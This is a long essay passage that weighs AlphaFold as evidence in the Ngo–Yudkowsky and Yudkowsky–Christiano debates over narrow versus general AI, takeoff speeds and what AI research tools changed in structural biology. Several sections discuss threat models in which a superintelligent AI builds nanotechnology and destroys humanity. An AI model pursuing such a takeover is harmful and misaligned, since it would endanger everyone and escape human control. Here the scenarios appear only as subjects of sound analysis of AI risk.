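In DeepMind's work on protein structure, the researchers, not the network, carried out several of Yudkowsky's steps. The first AlphaFold, which predicted distances and then folded the chain in a separate step, did best in the 2018 CASP contest. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, it scored 52.8 against 36.6 for the runner-up in the category for proteins with no usable template.

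The AlphaFold team could have kept refining a winning design, but replaced it with what Jumper and colleagues call "a completely different model". One change set aside a true generalisation about proteins to make the problem easier. The amino acids in a real protein form an unbroken chain, but AlphaFold 2 lets the chain break while it works out the structure. Every part can then move into place at the same time, without the difficult geometry of closing loops in the chain. A late stage of training penalises breaks, and a final adjustment removes most of the remaining faults.

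AlphaFold played no part in choosing its research question or planning how to answer it. Biologists had asked some fifty years earlier how a protein's sequence determines its shape, and the network cannot generate other questions.

Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaFold has no machinery for inventing concepts is more doubtful. Hydrogen bonds are weak attractions that hold much of a folded protein together. DeepMind gave the network no formula for scoring them, yet it builds them effectively. Training must have produced something inside the network that functions as a concept its designers left out. But chemists already understood hydrogen bonds, and AlphaFold can use whatever it learned about them only to produce protein coordinates. It cannot explain the idea or use it to design a motor. Ngo's qualification, that AlphaFold cannot generate concepts of the necessary power, is easier to defend.

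In September, Ngo and Yudkowsky had roughly agreed that a system with shallow knowledge could be recognised by its failure on examples slightly outside its training data. AlphaFold does well on a version of this test. It often predicts accurate structures for proteins that resemble nothing in its training set, including proteins with folds it has never seen, so its knowledge of proteins goes deeper than memorised shapes. However, AlphaFold answers the same question about each new protein, and gives the same kind of answer. The steps on Yudkowsky's list require a system to apply what it knows from one question to another.

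### How science differs from theorem-proving

Ngo and Yudkowsky did not expect success in mathematics to settle much about science either. Ngo predicted that mathematics would be like Go, within reach of fairly shallow methods once someone found new techniques. Yudkowsky also had the sense that mathematics was shallower than science. He would have been very surprised if keeping up with the best human mathematicians was harder for an AI than developing nanotechnology.

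Yudkowsky thought science was more dangerous because people have to judge the answers, the hypotheses are about the real world, and somebody has to design experiments. AlphaFold differs on all three points.

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a theorem-prover gains nothing from being convincing. When people judge an answer, it may succeed because it looks right. In the later conversation, Yudkowsky came across a report of three Massachusetts Institute of Technology students who had fooled scientific journals with computer-generated papers. AlphaFold gives no argument for its predictions, so nobody can check them line by line. But the predictions don't have to persuade anyone, because a laboratory can measure the protein, as in the CASP contest.

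Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions more directly with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. For 102 proteins, they used X-ray data to calculate maps of where the electrons are in each crystal, without using the published structures. They then measured how well AlphaFold's prediction and the published structure each matched the map. The average correlation was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published structures. Many predictions matched the maps remarkably closely, but some were wrong even where AlphaFold's confidence score was very high. Among amino acids with a score above 90, the median error was 0.6 ångström, and about 10% were out of place by more than 2 ångström. For comparison, the same protein typically differs by about 0.3 ångström between two crystal forms.

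AlphaFold's answers are harder to check than a proof, because checking them requires a laboratory, but much easier to check than a proposal for a new field of engineering. There might be no comparable measurement for judging such a proposal until someone had spent years trying to build what it describes.

Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating AlphaFold's predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and verifying the details by experiment. But every one of these hypotheses has the same form, a set of coordinates. Jumper and colleagues give the example of proteins that fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold can often predict their shape accurately, although its output includes no haem. A biologist who saw the resulting cavity might guess that something belongs there and ask what it is, but AlphaFold has no way to express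 that guess.

Because of this restricted form, AlphaFold does not model people, but the form also limits its scientific use, since the predictions do not account for other molecules that bind to the protein. Terwilliger and colleagues examined 733 amino acids that the published papers had singled out for discussion. In 53 of them, or 7%, AlphaFold's placement of the side chain, the part that sticks out from the backbone, was clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. The error rate was the same for amino acids in general, so a drug designer can't assume that the predictions are more reliable for the important parts of a protein.

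Designing an experiment requires predicting what would happen under each hypothesis and choosing a set-up where the predictions differ. Suppose a biologist thinks it equally likely that a binding site is open or closed. An experiment that gives the same result in both cases is useless. Another gives a signal 90% of the time if the site is open and 10% of the time if it is closed. If the signal appears, the probability that the site is open becomes

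(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Yudkowsky worried about the kind of planning involved in choosing useful experiments. AlphaFold predicts one structure and has no component that compares experiments. Its confidence scores can help a biologist decide what to measure, but the biologist makes the choice. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) argued for experiments in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, on behalf of the field most affected by the new predictions, and their argument remains strong.

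### Training samples that nobody has

Ngo suggested combining narrow systems, so that if a project doesn't have enough simulations to learn from, its developers can train another narrow system to help supply them. Yudkowsky answered that this cannot work when real tests are expensive, simulation is infeasible, and there are too few samples to train the AI that people currently know how to build. A system that generates samples has to learn what real ones look like from the same inadequate set.

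Information theory has a standard result, the data processing inequality, that makes the reasoning more exact, although Yudkowsky did not cite it. Let θ stand for the true relationship between designs and how they perform, D for the measurements people have, and S for the artificial samples that a program computes from D alone. Then

I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; D),

where I(θ; S) is the amount of information that the artificial samples carry about the true relationship, and I(θ; D) is the amount that the measurements carry. The program can rearrange what the measurements reveal, but it can't add to it.

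The argument doesn't apply when a computer can produce true samples with little computation. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games, and according to *AGI ruin* it surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day. This worked because a short program can apply the rules of Go and determine who won.

Ngo's suggestion also works for some problems between Go and nanotechnology. Suppose an accurate simulation of one molecule takes a computer a day. A laboratory with 100 computers could simulate 36,500 molecules in a year and train a fast network on the results. The network might then screen a million more in an hour, although all its training data would have come from the simulation. This requires a simulation that is slow but possible to run, and Yudkowsky was talking about problems for which no usable simulation exists.

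AlphaFold 2 is not a counterexample, even though its final network learned partly from an earlier network's predictions. Jumper and colleagues report that the same design reached high accuracy when it learned from measured structures alone, so the earlier network's predictions were already good enough to be useful for training. If the archive had contained only a few hundred structures, those predictions would probably have been poor, and the final network would have learned their errors.

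The second network also received new information, because the predictions covered sequences from real organisms. DeepMind kept only the more confident predictions. It then cut proteins into pieces and showed the second network fewer evolutionary relatives, so that the network had to reach the same answers with less help. Real sequences were plentiful, with more than two billion in one of the databases that AlphaFold searches for relatives. The inequality still holds if D includes the sequences as well as the measured structures. It limits how much information the data contain, but a better training method can get more use out of the same data.

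If each of the roughly 100,000 different proteins took six months, the measured structures represent about 50,000 years of laboratory work. Biologists did that work for their own reasons, and it happened to provide the data DeepMind needed. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* recounts that researchers had applied machine learning to biological systems for more than three decades, and that the growth of the archive made the more ambitious attempts possible. PHD, a successful program from 1996, predicted only a protein's local patterns, such as which stretches of the chain coil into helices.

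So the protein case supports Yudkowsky's argument, but the number of samples a system needs is not fixed. AlphaFold 2 was much more accurate than the first AlphaFold, which competed in 2018. Newer structures can't explain the improvement, because AlphaFold 2 learned only from structures released by the end of April 2018. Larger sequence databases probably helped, but so did the new design, which according to Jumper and colleagues "learns far more efficiently from the limited data". If a field has too few samples for today's AI, better methods may make the existing samples sufficient. Yudkowsky's argument allows for this because it refers to the current level of AI technology.

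This qualification supports Ngo's hopes for narrow AI less than it might seem to. People had to do open-ended research to invent the more efficient design. Yudkowsky also thought a mind much smarter than a human could learn from less evidence than people need. By that reasoning, the general systems he feared are the ones most likely to cope with a shortage of samples. *AGI ruin* makes a similar point about nanotechnology. A million training runs that each fail to build it would cost too much, so any system that succeeded would have to apply abilities learned elsewhere.

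AlphaFold's main training stage used around 10 million examples, sampled repeatedly from the same structures and predictions. There is no similar archive of working nanofactories to train on. The Protein Data Bank does include many proteins that are a sort of natural molecular machine, and that may be enough for the early, protein-based steps towards nanotechnology. It has nothing comparable for the stiffer materials that later generations of machines would use.

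### Directed effort and flashes of insight

Near the end of their discussion of nanotechnology, Ngo and Yudkowsky compared two pictures of discovery, one as goal-directed effort and the other as flashes of insight. If discovery comes from flashes of insight, an AI could supply them without having aims of its own, and AlphaFold would be a reasonable model of a future scientist.

Yudkowsky, who accepted only the first picture, compared the question to a watch. Someone who doesn't know what moves the hands might think the second hand and the minute hand turn at different speeds for unrelated reasons. Inside the watch, they share a battery and a timing mechanism, with a few gears between them. He thought insight likewise looks separate from purpose only to someone who can't see the machinery behind it. A person walking down the street doesn't plan each step, but they learned to walk as a baby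 by falling over, and their ancestors who fell more often left fewer children. He thought scientists train their intuition in much the same way.

He also objected to Ngo's word "effortful". He said that an AI that turned everything into paperclips would be neither effortful nor effortless, so effort was not a basic property of minds.

The point about trained intuition applies quite well to AlphaFold. Its predictions may look like insight, but it can make them only because training corrected it millions of times against measured structures. Unlike a scientist's intuition, AlphaFold's came from corrections that other people organised. The process had a real purpose behind it, as Yudkowsky insisted. But in the terms of Ngo's comparison with sport, that purpose belonged to the coach, DeepMind, so the network did not need one of its own.

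Structural biology involves both pattern-matching and directed work. AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein sequence will take, which is mostly pattern-matching. Deciding which protein matters, getting it to crystallise, and working out why a measurement disagrees with a theory are directed work, because each step depends on what the researcher wants to find out and what went wrong last time.

AlphaFold's predictions can help researchers determine protein structures experimentally by X-ray crystallography. When X-rays pass through a crystal, a detector records how strong the scattered beams are but not their phases, the relative timing of the waves, which are needed to calculate the structure. In a method called molecular replacement, researchers estimate the phases from a model that closely resembles the protein. They used to depend on finding a similar structure in the archive. *AlphaFold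 two years on* describes how they can now often start from an AlphaFold prediction, which has worked even for some proteins where every model from the archive had failed. This saves them experiments they might otherwise have needed.

*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a software tool called PredictAndBuild that turns this into a loop. AlphaFold predicts a structure, the software rebuilds it to fit the X-ray data, and the improved model guides the next prediction. AlphaFold does the pattern-matching, while a separate program provides the direction by keeping the parts of each prediction that fit the measured data.

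The loop counts against Yudkowsky's view that the second picture is simply false, because its useful guesses come from a component that has no purpose. But he had already allowed for this division of labour in a machine mathematician. The division works only if the direction is simple enough to write down in advance. In crystallography it is, because researchers can check whether each model fits the data better than the last one. Nobody has a comparable measure for the steps on Yudkowsky's list. When a researcher abandons the old question, the old way of scoring answers no longer applies.

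Ngo imagined that developers might train a model on scientific papers and then adjust it until it produced credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, though he admitted one step seemed "quite magical". Yudkowsky didn't rule this out, but he thought a model able to do it would probably have been trained beyond the point where shallowness kept it safe. He also doubted that the papers contained the most important part of science, which he believed passes from mentor to student in rare lineages.

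He took one version of the second picture more seriously, in which a machine might be a skilled scientist by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He could not rule this out, but it would greatly surprise him. He was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable, correct science papers, and he largely expected the same of GPT-5, which he pictured as GPT-3 with more layers and more training. OpenAI's later models also learned from rewards for success at tasks, so they are not a clean test of that forecast.

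Correct papers would not have settled the matter for him anyway. If a model wrote them, he would ask whether its many shallow patterns had added up to something deep. Outsiders could not tell from the papers alone. They would need to see how the model performed on problems unlike any it had trained on, which is the test he and Ngo had proposed for shallow knowledge.

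## Whether anyone's theory predicted AlphaFold

Ngo listed protein folding among the successes that encouraged him, and Yudkowsky could also fit AlphaFold 2 into his view once it existed. Explaining a result afterwards supports a theory less than forecasting it does, because someone with a flexible enough theory can explain almost any result. AlphaFold favours one view over the other only if that view gave more reason to expect it.

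### How far one result can shift belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. For two views, A and B,

P(A | result) / P(B | result) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(result | A) / P(result | B)],

where P(result | A) is the probability that someone who was sure of A would have given the result in advance.

Let A be the view that AI can become very capable without becoming agentic, and B the view that the two usually come together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader finds them equally likely, and that a believer in A would have given a 90% chance to an AI predicting protein structures accurately by 2020, and a believer in B 80%. After AlphaFold, the reader should put A at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If the believer in B would have given only a 30% chance, A rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, even though AlphaFold is equally impressive in both cases.

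Several results that are each weak evidence can add up. Ngo's list had five items: chess, Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding. If believers in A would have given each one a 90% chance and believers in B 80%, all five together would raise a reader's confidence in A from 50% to about 64%. This calculation treats the five as independent, but four of them came from deep learning within about five years, and a believer in B who had seen AI win at Go would have raised the forecast for the others. The real shift should therefore be smaller.

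Yudkowsky's estimate for AlphaFold was probably closer to 80% than to 30%, judging by his conversation with Ngo on 5 September 2021. His model of intelligence ruled out very little. When the two discussed how skills generalise, he expected an AI with a superhuman skill to go on to take over the world, at a speed that depended on the skill, with theorem-proving among the slower cases. But he said this more than nine months after AlphaFold 2 won its contest, so it can't count as a forecast.

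Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3 generalised even more widely than he had argued in his 2008 debate with Hanson, but AlphaFold 2 fits Hanson's expectation of separate training for each domain. Its designers built the geometry of proteins into the network, and it only predicts protein structures. Yudkowsky contrasted OpenAI's method of adding more layers with DeepMind's "more complex artifacts", naming AlphaFold 2 as an example, and he doubted that more layers alone would be the first route to AGI.

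### AlphaFold in the dispute over takeoff speeds

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modestly useful to transformative. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano forecast that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years. He argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one, and that this one would already transform the world.

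Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay on 14 September, starting with Yudkowsky's running commentary. He used AlphaFold to dispute the inference that a slightly worse AI would have a slightly smaller effect. He wrote that the first AlphaFold "presaged" AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods of finding a protein's shape. In his view, neither had affected the world much, because people could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic.

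He guaranteed that after any sudden takeoff, people could look back and find earlier systems that had pointed towards the final one, but he thought this would prove little. A precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might have far less than 95% of the effect. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's design but haven't travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also asked which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

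Both Christiano and Yudkowsky could cite AlphaFold's history in support of their views. Christiano could point to the 2018 version, which won its contest and gave two years' warning of AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky could point out that usefulness rose less smoothly than the technology. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's typical error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entrant's was about twice that width, which is too large for much of the detailed work biologists do with structures.

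Yudkowsky's remark about the lack of impact is weaker evidence. He had made the same point earlier that day, when he and Ngo discussed which technologies would reach the market before AGI. He said it was "no coincidence" that people hadn't done much with AlphaFold 2 and that it had made no visible difference to GDP. But DeepMind had published the method only two months earlier, and a new drug takes years to develop. Even a great success would be hard to see in world output, since a tool that added $10 billion a year to an economy of about $100 trillion would raise output by 0.01%. Christiano would not have expected AlphaFold to show up in GDP by September 2021 either, so the lack of impact does not favour Yudkowsky.

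A later summary of the debate, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, lists AlphaFold and AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's preferred examples of sudden improvement over earlier programs. Christiano preferred the Industrial Revolution and chess programs, which improved gradually. The summary also criticizes both men for sometimes playing "reference class tennis", answering one comparison with another that better suited their own side.

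When Christiano and Yudkowsky continued the discussion a week later with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, Christiano estimated how far DeepMind's Go programs had run ahead of the trend. Before DeepMind, Go programs had gained roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After deducting for faster hardware and for the way self-play exaggerates ratings, he settled on a best guess of about ten years. Yudkowsky had worried that someone might have picked a measure in hindsight to make the jump look small, and Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014.

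Christiano thought such a jump was possible because few people had been trying to write better Go programs. In his view, big jumps become rarer as a technology becomes more important and attracts more investment. This makes AlphaFold less awkward for him, because most of its competitors were academic groups, and DeepMind had far more computing power and engineering staff. But this depends on how widely one defines the field. Protein structure prediction was a small field in 2018, though deep learning was already a large one, and AlphaFold 2 belongs to both.

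Christiano also never ruled out jumps. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Even if everyone agreed to call AlphaFold a jump, it would therefore be only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view over his. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky had no "short-term predictions about AI being different" from other technologies. Yudkowsky had said he expected such a difference, but his forecasts were mostly about the end of the process.

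### What forecasters expected

Yudkowsky also claimed in his exchange with Christiano that people persuaded by the essay *Takeoff Speeds* were the sort of people whom AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had surprised. Forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, provide a loose test of this claim because they have tended to agree with Christiano's model.

From early 2019, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a breakthrough in predicting protein folding by 2031 above 80%. So the event did not surprise them, but its date probably did. If they had spread 80% evenly over the twelve years from 2019 to 2030, they would have given about 13% to a breakthrough by the end of 2020. AlphaFold 2 also technically did not meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough, so the 13% is for a somewhat different event.

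The forecasts for Go were similar. The median forecast that a program would beat a top player in 2016 rose from about 30% to about 90% after DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. The 30% figure may partly reflect a hint of a breakthrough that Hassabis had given before the question opened. There was no good forecasting question for GPT-3. Forecasters had overestimated progress on one language benchmark, mainly because of the question's wording.

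These forecasts give Yudkowsky's claim some support on timing, but he did no better himself. He told Ngo that he could in principle have predicted in 2014 that AI would beat top human players at Go within two years, but that he hadn't and couldn't recall anyone who had. He explained that it is very hard to tell how much thinking a task requires and how far known methods will scale.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3's abilities supported Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said they were some evidence for a similar view held by "Dario", because Dario had made something like an advance prediction. He presumably meant Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. This did not persuade Yudkowsky that a much larger GPT, with 300 trillion parameters, would match a human. But he accepted that predicting a result in advance counts in favor of a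 view, even if others can also explain the result.

### When success shows that a task was shallow

Yudkowsky's remarks about Go suggest how he could explain any success by a narrow system. In the conversation with Ngo on 14 September, he said he mostly didn't expect a long period in which AI could raise GDP but not scale further. If it happened, he would have no right to complain, because the obvious explanation would be that some valuable task had "proved tractable to non-deeply-general AI systems". He compared this with his failure to foresee what happened with Go, and said that even in a game with completely known rules, it can be hard to work out what level of ability will be enough to solve a problem.

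Together these remarks imply that when an AI without deep general intelligence does something earlier than expected, its success partly shows that the task was shallower than it looked. This is a reasonable inference, since people once wrongly thought chess required the height of human reasoning. But if every success of a narrow system only shows that its task was shallow, no success can count against the claim that deep tasks require deep general intelligence.

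Whether the claim can fail depends on what its holder said about the task beforehand. Suppose a believer thinks that narrow systems have a 90% chance of doing any shallow task by a given date and no chance of doing a deep one. Let q be the probability that the believer had given to the task's being shallow. The believer's forecast of success is then

0.9 × q.

A rival who thinks depth makes no difference forecasts 90% whatever the task. Starting from even odds, a success leaves the believer's theory with a probability of

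0.9q / (0.9q + 0.9) = q / (q + 1).

If the believer had been 80% sure that the task was shallow, the theory's probability drops from 50% to 44%. If the believer had been only 20% sure, it drops to 17%. In both cases the believer will now say that the task was shallow all along, but the theory loses much more probability in the second.

For protein folding, Yudkowsky's q is unclear. He had described a superintelligence solving it on the way to nanotechnology, which implies that a superintelligence could do it but leaves open whether a weaker system could too. A critic could say that choosing folding as an early feat for a superintelligence suggested a low q. Yudkowsky could reply that he only needed a feat that was possible.

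His forecasts about self-driving cars allowed for more than one outcome. On 5 September he said it would not surprise him in the least if the world ended before self-driving cars were sold on the mass market. He gave more than half of his probability to scenarios in which AGI companies could build such cars but regulators would take too long to approve them. In other scenarios, limited AI would learn to drive long before AGI. On 14 September he told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars, and in November he softened this to a very tentative guess. Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several cities, which counts against the 14 September statement but fits his scenarios in which limited AI was enough.

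He did name some tasks that he thought narrow systems could not do first. One was building a tiny machine or organism that makes two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and puts them on a plate. He expected the first system able to do this to be the world-ending kind. Asked for the general principle, he said the bar was something like inventing an engineering discipline for a domain where nobody can run lots of detailed simulations that take little compute. Ngo thought that was a reasonable bar.

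AlphaFold comes nowhere near making the strawberries, so it doesn't test the strawberry claim. A harmless AI might one day make them, which would disprove the claim. Confirming it would be much harder, because if Yudkowsky is right, few people would survive to record the result. His forecasts with earlier dates are therefore more useful, such as his forecast that GPT-4 would not write sound science papers. He also said in a November comment that he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which AI systems could dramatically raise world GDP and people really used them for that.

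### The dispute over advance predictions

Ngo made a similar complaint about the theory beneath Yudkowsky's forecasts. Yudkowsky treats consequentialism as a less technical version of expected utility theory, in which an agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of each outcome o if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is how much the agent wants the outcome. Ngo asked what successful predictions anyone had made with this theory, beyond fitting what people already knew.

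Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo programme was better evidence than anything in economics, since creatures that evolved on the savannah had gone to the Moon. Ngo said he was asking for predictions. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's deep predictions rarely look new, because common sense already covers them. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex, which a sceptic may call obvious even though creatures could in principle have enjoyed rolling down hills instead. Ngo agreed that most of a deep theory's predictions will be familiar, but pointed out that researchers have also derived new ones from evolution.

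When pressed further, Yudkowsky predicted that if developers train a large network until it solves "lots of novel problems", it will tend to value some outcomes more than others, judge how likely different futures are, and divide its limited resources between competing plans accordingly. Ngo answered that he wanted predictions that had already succeeded.

This forecast does not cover AlphaFold, because AlphaFold solves only one kind of problem. Neither supporters nor critics of the theory have reason to expect AlphaFold to develop wants, so it is almost no evidence either way. A system that solved many new kinds of problem without weighing outcomes in this way would be much stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's theory.

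Yudkowsky argued that demanding advance predictions was unfair because only two general optimisers were available to study, natural selection and humans, and people had already seen what both did. He compared himself to a man lost in a forest who works out which way is north without a map, then walks on with less confidence than a map would give him. Ngo didn't think he was asking for helplessness. He said that people have often been badly wrong about how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and that successful predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. He saw their absence as a large warning sign and thought Yudkowsky was denying that this kind of warning existed.

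Yudkowsky then asked whether Ngo had demanded the same of *Takeoff Speeds*, much of which explains why its view need not fit the history of human evolution. The question was fair, and it also applies to Ngo, who admitted that he had come up with his own account of deep learning's success in hindsight. But if no side made an advance prediction, everyone should be less confident, including Yudkowsky.

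The argument continued in public comments, which Shah and Yudkowsky quote. Yudkowsky wrote that Ngo was holding two kinds of idea to the same standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, which astronomers used to predict the existence of Neptune, while probability theory is a tool for reasoning, and nobody expects it to make predictions like that. He thought the right question was how anyone knows that a real system resembles the abstraction.

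Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to yield predictions at all. He compared his position to hearing the investor George Soros say that some event confirmed his theory of reflexivity, according to which investors' beliefs change the markets they are about. A listener who doesn't understand the theory himself can't tell whether the prediction follows from it. Impressive advance predictions, like bets, would help separate a precise concept from a suggestive metaphor. For AlphaFold, this is the better of the two arguments. Yudkowsky may be right that consequentialism is more like arithmetic than like gravity, but an outsider still needs some way to check whether "hard problems need it" covers a problem like protein folding, and in 2021 the only way was to ask Yudkowsky.

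The earlier dispute about recursive self-improvement shows why the check matters. Yudkowsky explained his failure to foresee deep learning with what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, which says that people imagine failing at the interesting part of a problem but usually fail earlier at something boring. He had concentrated on an exciting way for AI to become powerful and missed the dull one of using far more computing power. He maintained that his argument had been correct about its own subject and that other things had simply happened first. Ngo objected that such an argument supports predictions only with an extra premise, that nothing else will make its subject less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said the lesson was to state such premises explicitly. Yudkowsky's argument about consequentialism needs the same kind of premise, and Ngo's hopes depend on that premise being false. It would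 be false if, for example, a long run of narrow systems did much of what people need from AI, and AlphaFold could be an early example of such a system.

### Mathematics as a second test

Ngo also expected AI to master mathematics early and, as with Go, by fairly shallow methods, although on 5 September he had in mind a system that understood mathematics more deeply than people do. Yudkowsky had accepted that a shallow system might do mathematics too. In a comment on Ngo's September write-up, he said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, before the world ends. He called designing nanomachinery a different order of problem.

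In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored well enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by 2026 such models were working on open research problems. Ngo was therefore right that AI would become very strong at mathematics early. It is less clear whether shallow methods were enough, because these were general language models with a great deal of further training, and far less narrow than AlphaFold. Yudkowsky also allowed for early success in mathematics, so it gives little reason to favor either view.

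### AlphaFold as evidence of what intelligence can do

Yudkowsky and his critics did give very different odds on whether any AI could work out how proteins fold with a realistic amount of computing power, as his nanotechnology scenario required. In *AGI ruin* he cites AlphaFold 2 as support for his view, and in the same list he cites AlphaZero against people who expect AI to reach human ability and then stall.

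Suppose he would have given folding a 90% chance of being feasible and a critic would have given it 5%. Someone who started with even odds between them should move to about 95% in his favour after AlphaFold. These numbers are invented too, but the gap between them reflects a real disagreement. On this question AlphaFold is evidence of danger, even though it is harmless itself. If a critic had given folding a 50% chance of being feasible, and the remaining steps of the scenario a 20% chance if it was, AlphaFold doubles the critic's probability for the whole scenario, from 10% to 20%.

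The remaining 20% should move much less. AlphaFold is less accurate when it finds few evolutionary relatives of a protein, and a newly invented protein may have none, although a designer can choose simple, stable shapes. Predicting a protein's shape is also a different task from finding a protein that does a particular job, let alone a set of proteins that build a factory.

Ngo could take comfort from AlphaFold while Yudkowsky took it as a warning, and neither was mistaken. Ngo was asking what kind of system can solve a hard problem, and Yudkowsky, when he answered his critics, was asking whether the problem could be solved at all. AlphaFold also removed one advantage a superintelligence might have had over everyone else, because any biologist with a graphics processor can now predict protein structures.

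## Whether narrow tools can do research without an agent to direct them

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed nanotechnology in autumn 2021, Ngo expected people to find ways of combining narrow systems so that they did "more and more work". Yudkowsky saw "huge barriers to doing huge things with narrow AI in small amounts of time". Economists have since measured what biologists did with AlphaFold 2, and some research groups have used language models to direct similar tools.

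### What laboratories did with the predictions

In July 2021 DeepMind posted predicted structures for about 365,000 proteins, including almost all human ones. A year later it had posted more than 200 million. Measuring one structure in a laboratory can cost $100,000 or more, so one might expect laboratories to measure fewer once they had the predictions. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked for a drop in deposits to the Protein Data Bank. They removed near-duplicates and proteins from the virus that causes COVID-19, which left 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024.

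The rate of deposits did not fall. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data that researchers had collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Researchers also did not shift to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, since its average confidence in the proteins they measured dropped by only about one point on the 100-point scale.

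AlphaFold did change how teams determined protein structures. About three-quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, and almost nine-tenths of those relied on molecular replacement, which starts from a model resembling the protein. Before AlphaFold, teams whose protein had no similar structure in the archive used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often than other teams. By early 2024 the gap was less than 10 points. Most teams also report which starting model they used. Among teams that used molecular replacement on a protein without a similar measured structure, more than half were starting from an AlphaFold prediction by the end of the period, compared with about 10% of teams whose protein did have a similar structure.

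AlphaFold, a narrow tool, made it easier to measure protein structures by experiment, and people kept doing the experiments. Hill and Stein give two possible reasons. Structural biologists may prefer the work they trained for, in which case some of the new measurements add little. The experiments may also show things AlphaFold doesn't, because it usually predicts a protein in its default state, while an experiment can show the protein's shape when a particular drug is bound to it. Leading journals have kept publishing measured structures at the same rate, which suggests that other biologists still find them useful.

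Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared individual researchers instead of counting the whole field's output. They matched researchers who cited AlphaFold 2 with structural biologists who had not, based on publication record, speciality and location, and tracked how each group's output changed after the first citation. This difference-in-differences design removes any fixed gap between the groups, but not one that was already growing.

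After the first citation, researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 deposited about 45% more structures than the comparison group but published only 2.5% more papers. The papers figure is less reliable because the groups' publication counts were already diverging in earlier years. For deposits, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tested whether the rise could reflect ambitious researchers adopting every new method. They found no similar rise among researchers who took up other leading techniques, but they say they cannot rule out hidden differences between the groups. Google DeepMind supported the study, and Innovation Growth Lab, which published it, says it kept full control of the method and the report.

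A 45% rise in deposits among users is hard to reconcile with a flat total. If users had been making a fifth of all deposits and everyone else had carried on as before, the total would have risen by 9%, but Hill and Stein saw at most a slight increase. Perhaps users made up a smaller share, or other researchers deposited less, or the users would have produced more anyway. The safest reading is that AlphaFold helped its users with one kind of experiment and that the field as a whole gained much less.

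### Whether research moved to new ground

Hill and Stein also studied the biologists who use protein structures without measuring them. Their design relies on AlphaFold having told biologists little about proteins whose structure they already knew. Of 546,646 proteins in a curated database, about 8% had a measured structure before July 2021. If a lack of structures had been holding research back, the number of papers on the other 92% should have grown faster once predictions became available.

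Excluding papers that reported structures, research on proteins with previously unsolved structures rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on proteins with solved ones, reaching 35 to 40% by 2024. Papers about the previously unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that an unrelated event around 2021 caused the shift.

The figure is a ratio, so it does not measure how much research grew in total. For example, if each group of proteins went from 100 papers a year to 109 for the unsolved group and 91 for the solved group, the ratio would rise by about 20% while the total stayed the same. AlphaFold may have increased the amount of protein research, but Hill and Stein measured a change in its direction.

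Research on fertilisation shows how an AlphaFold prediction can lead to a discovery. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found that a protein on zebrafish eggs, called Bouncer, is essential for fertilisation, and had spent years trying to learn how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had known was involved in reproduction. From this the team guessed that three sperm proteins, including Tmem81, join together to recognise Bouncer, and confirmed this with experiments. AlphaFold provided a clue, but the team knew how to use it and designed the tests.

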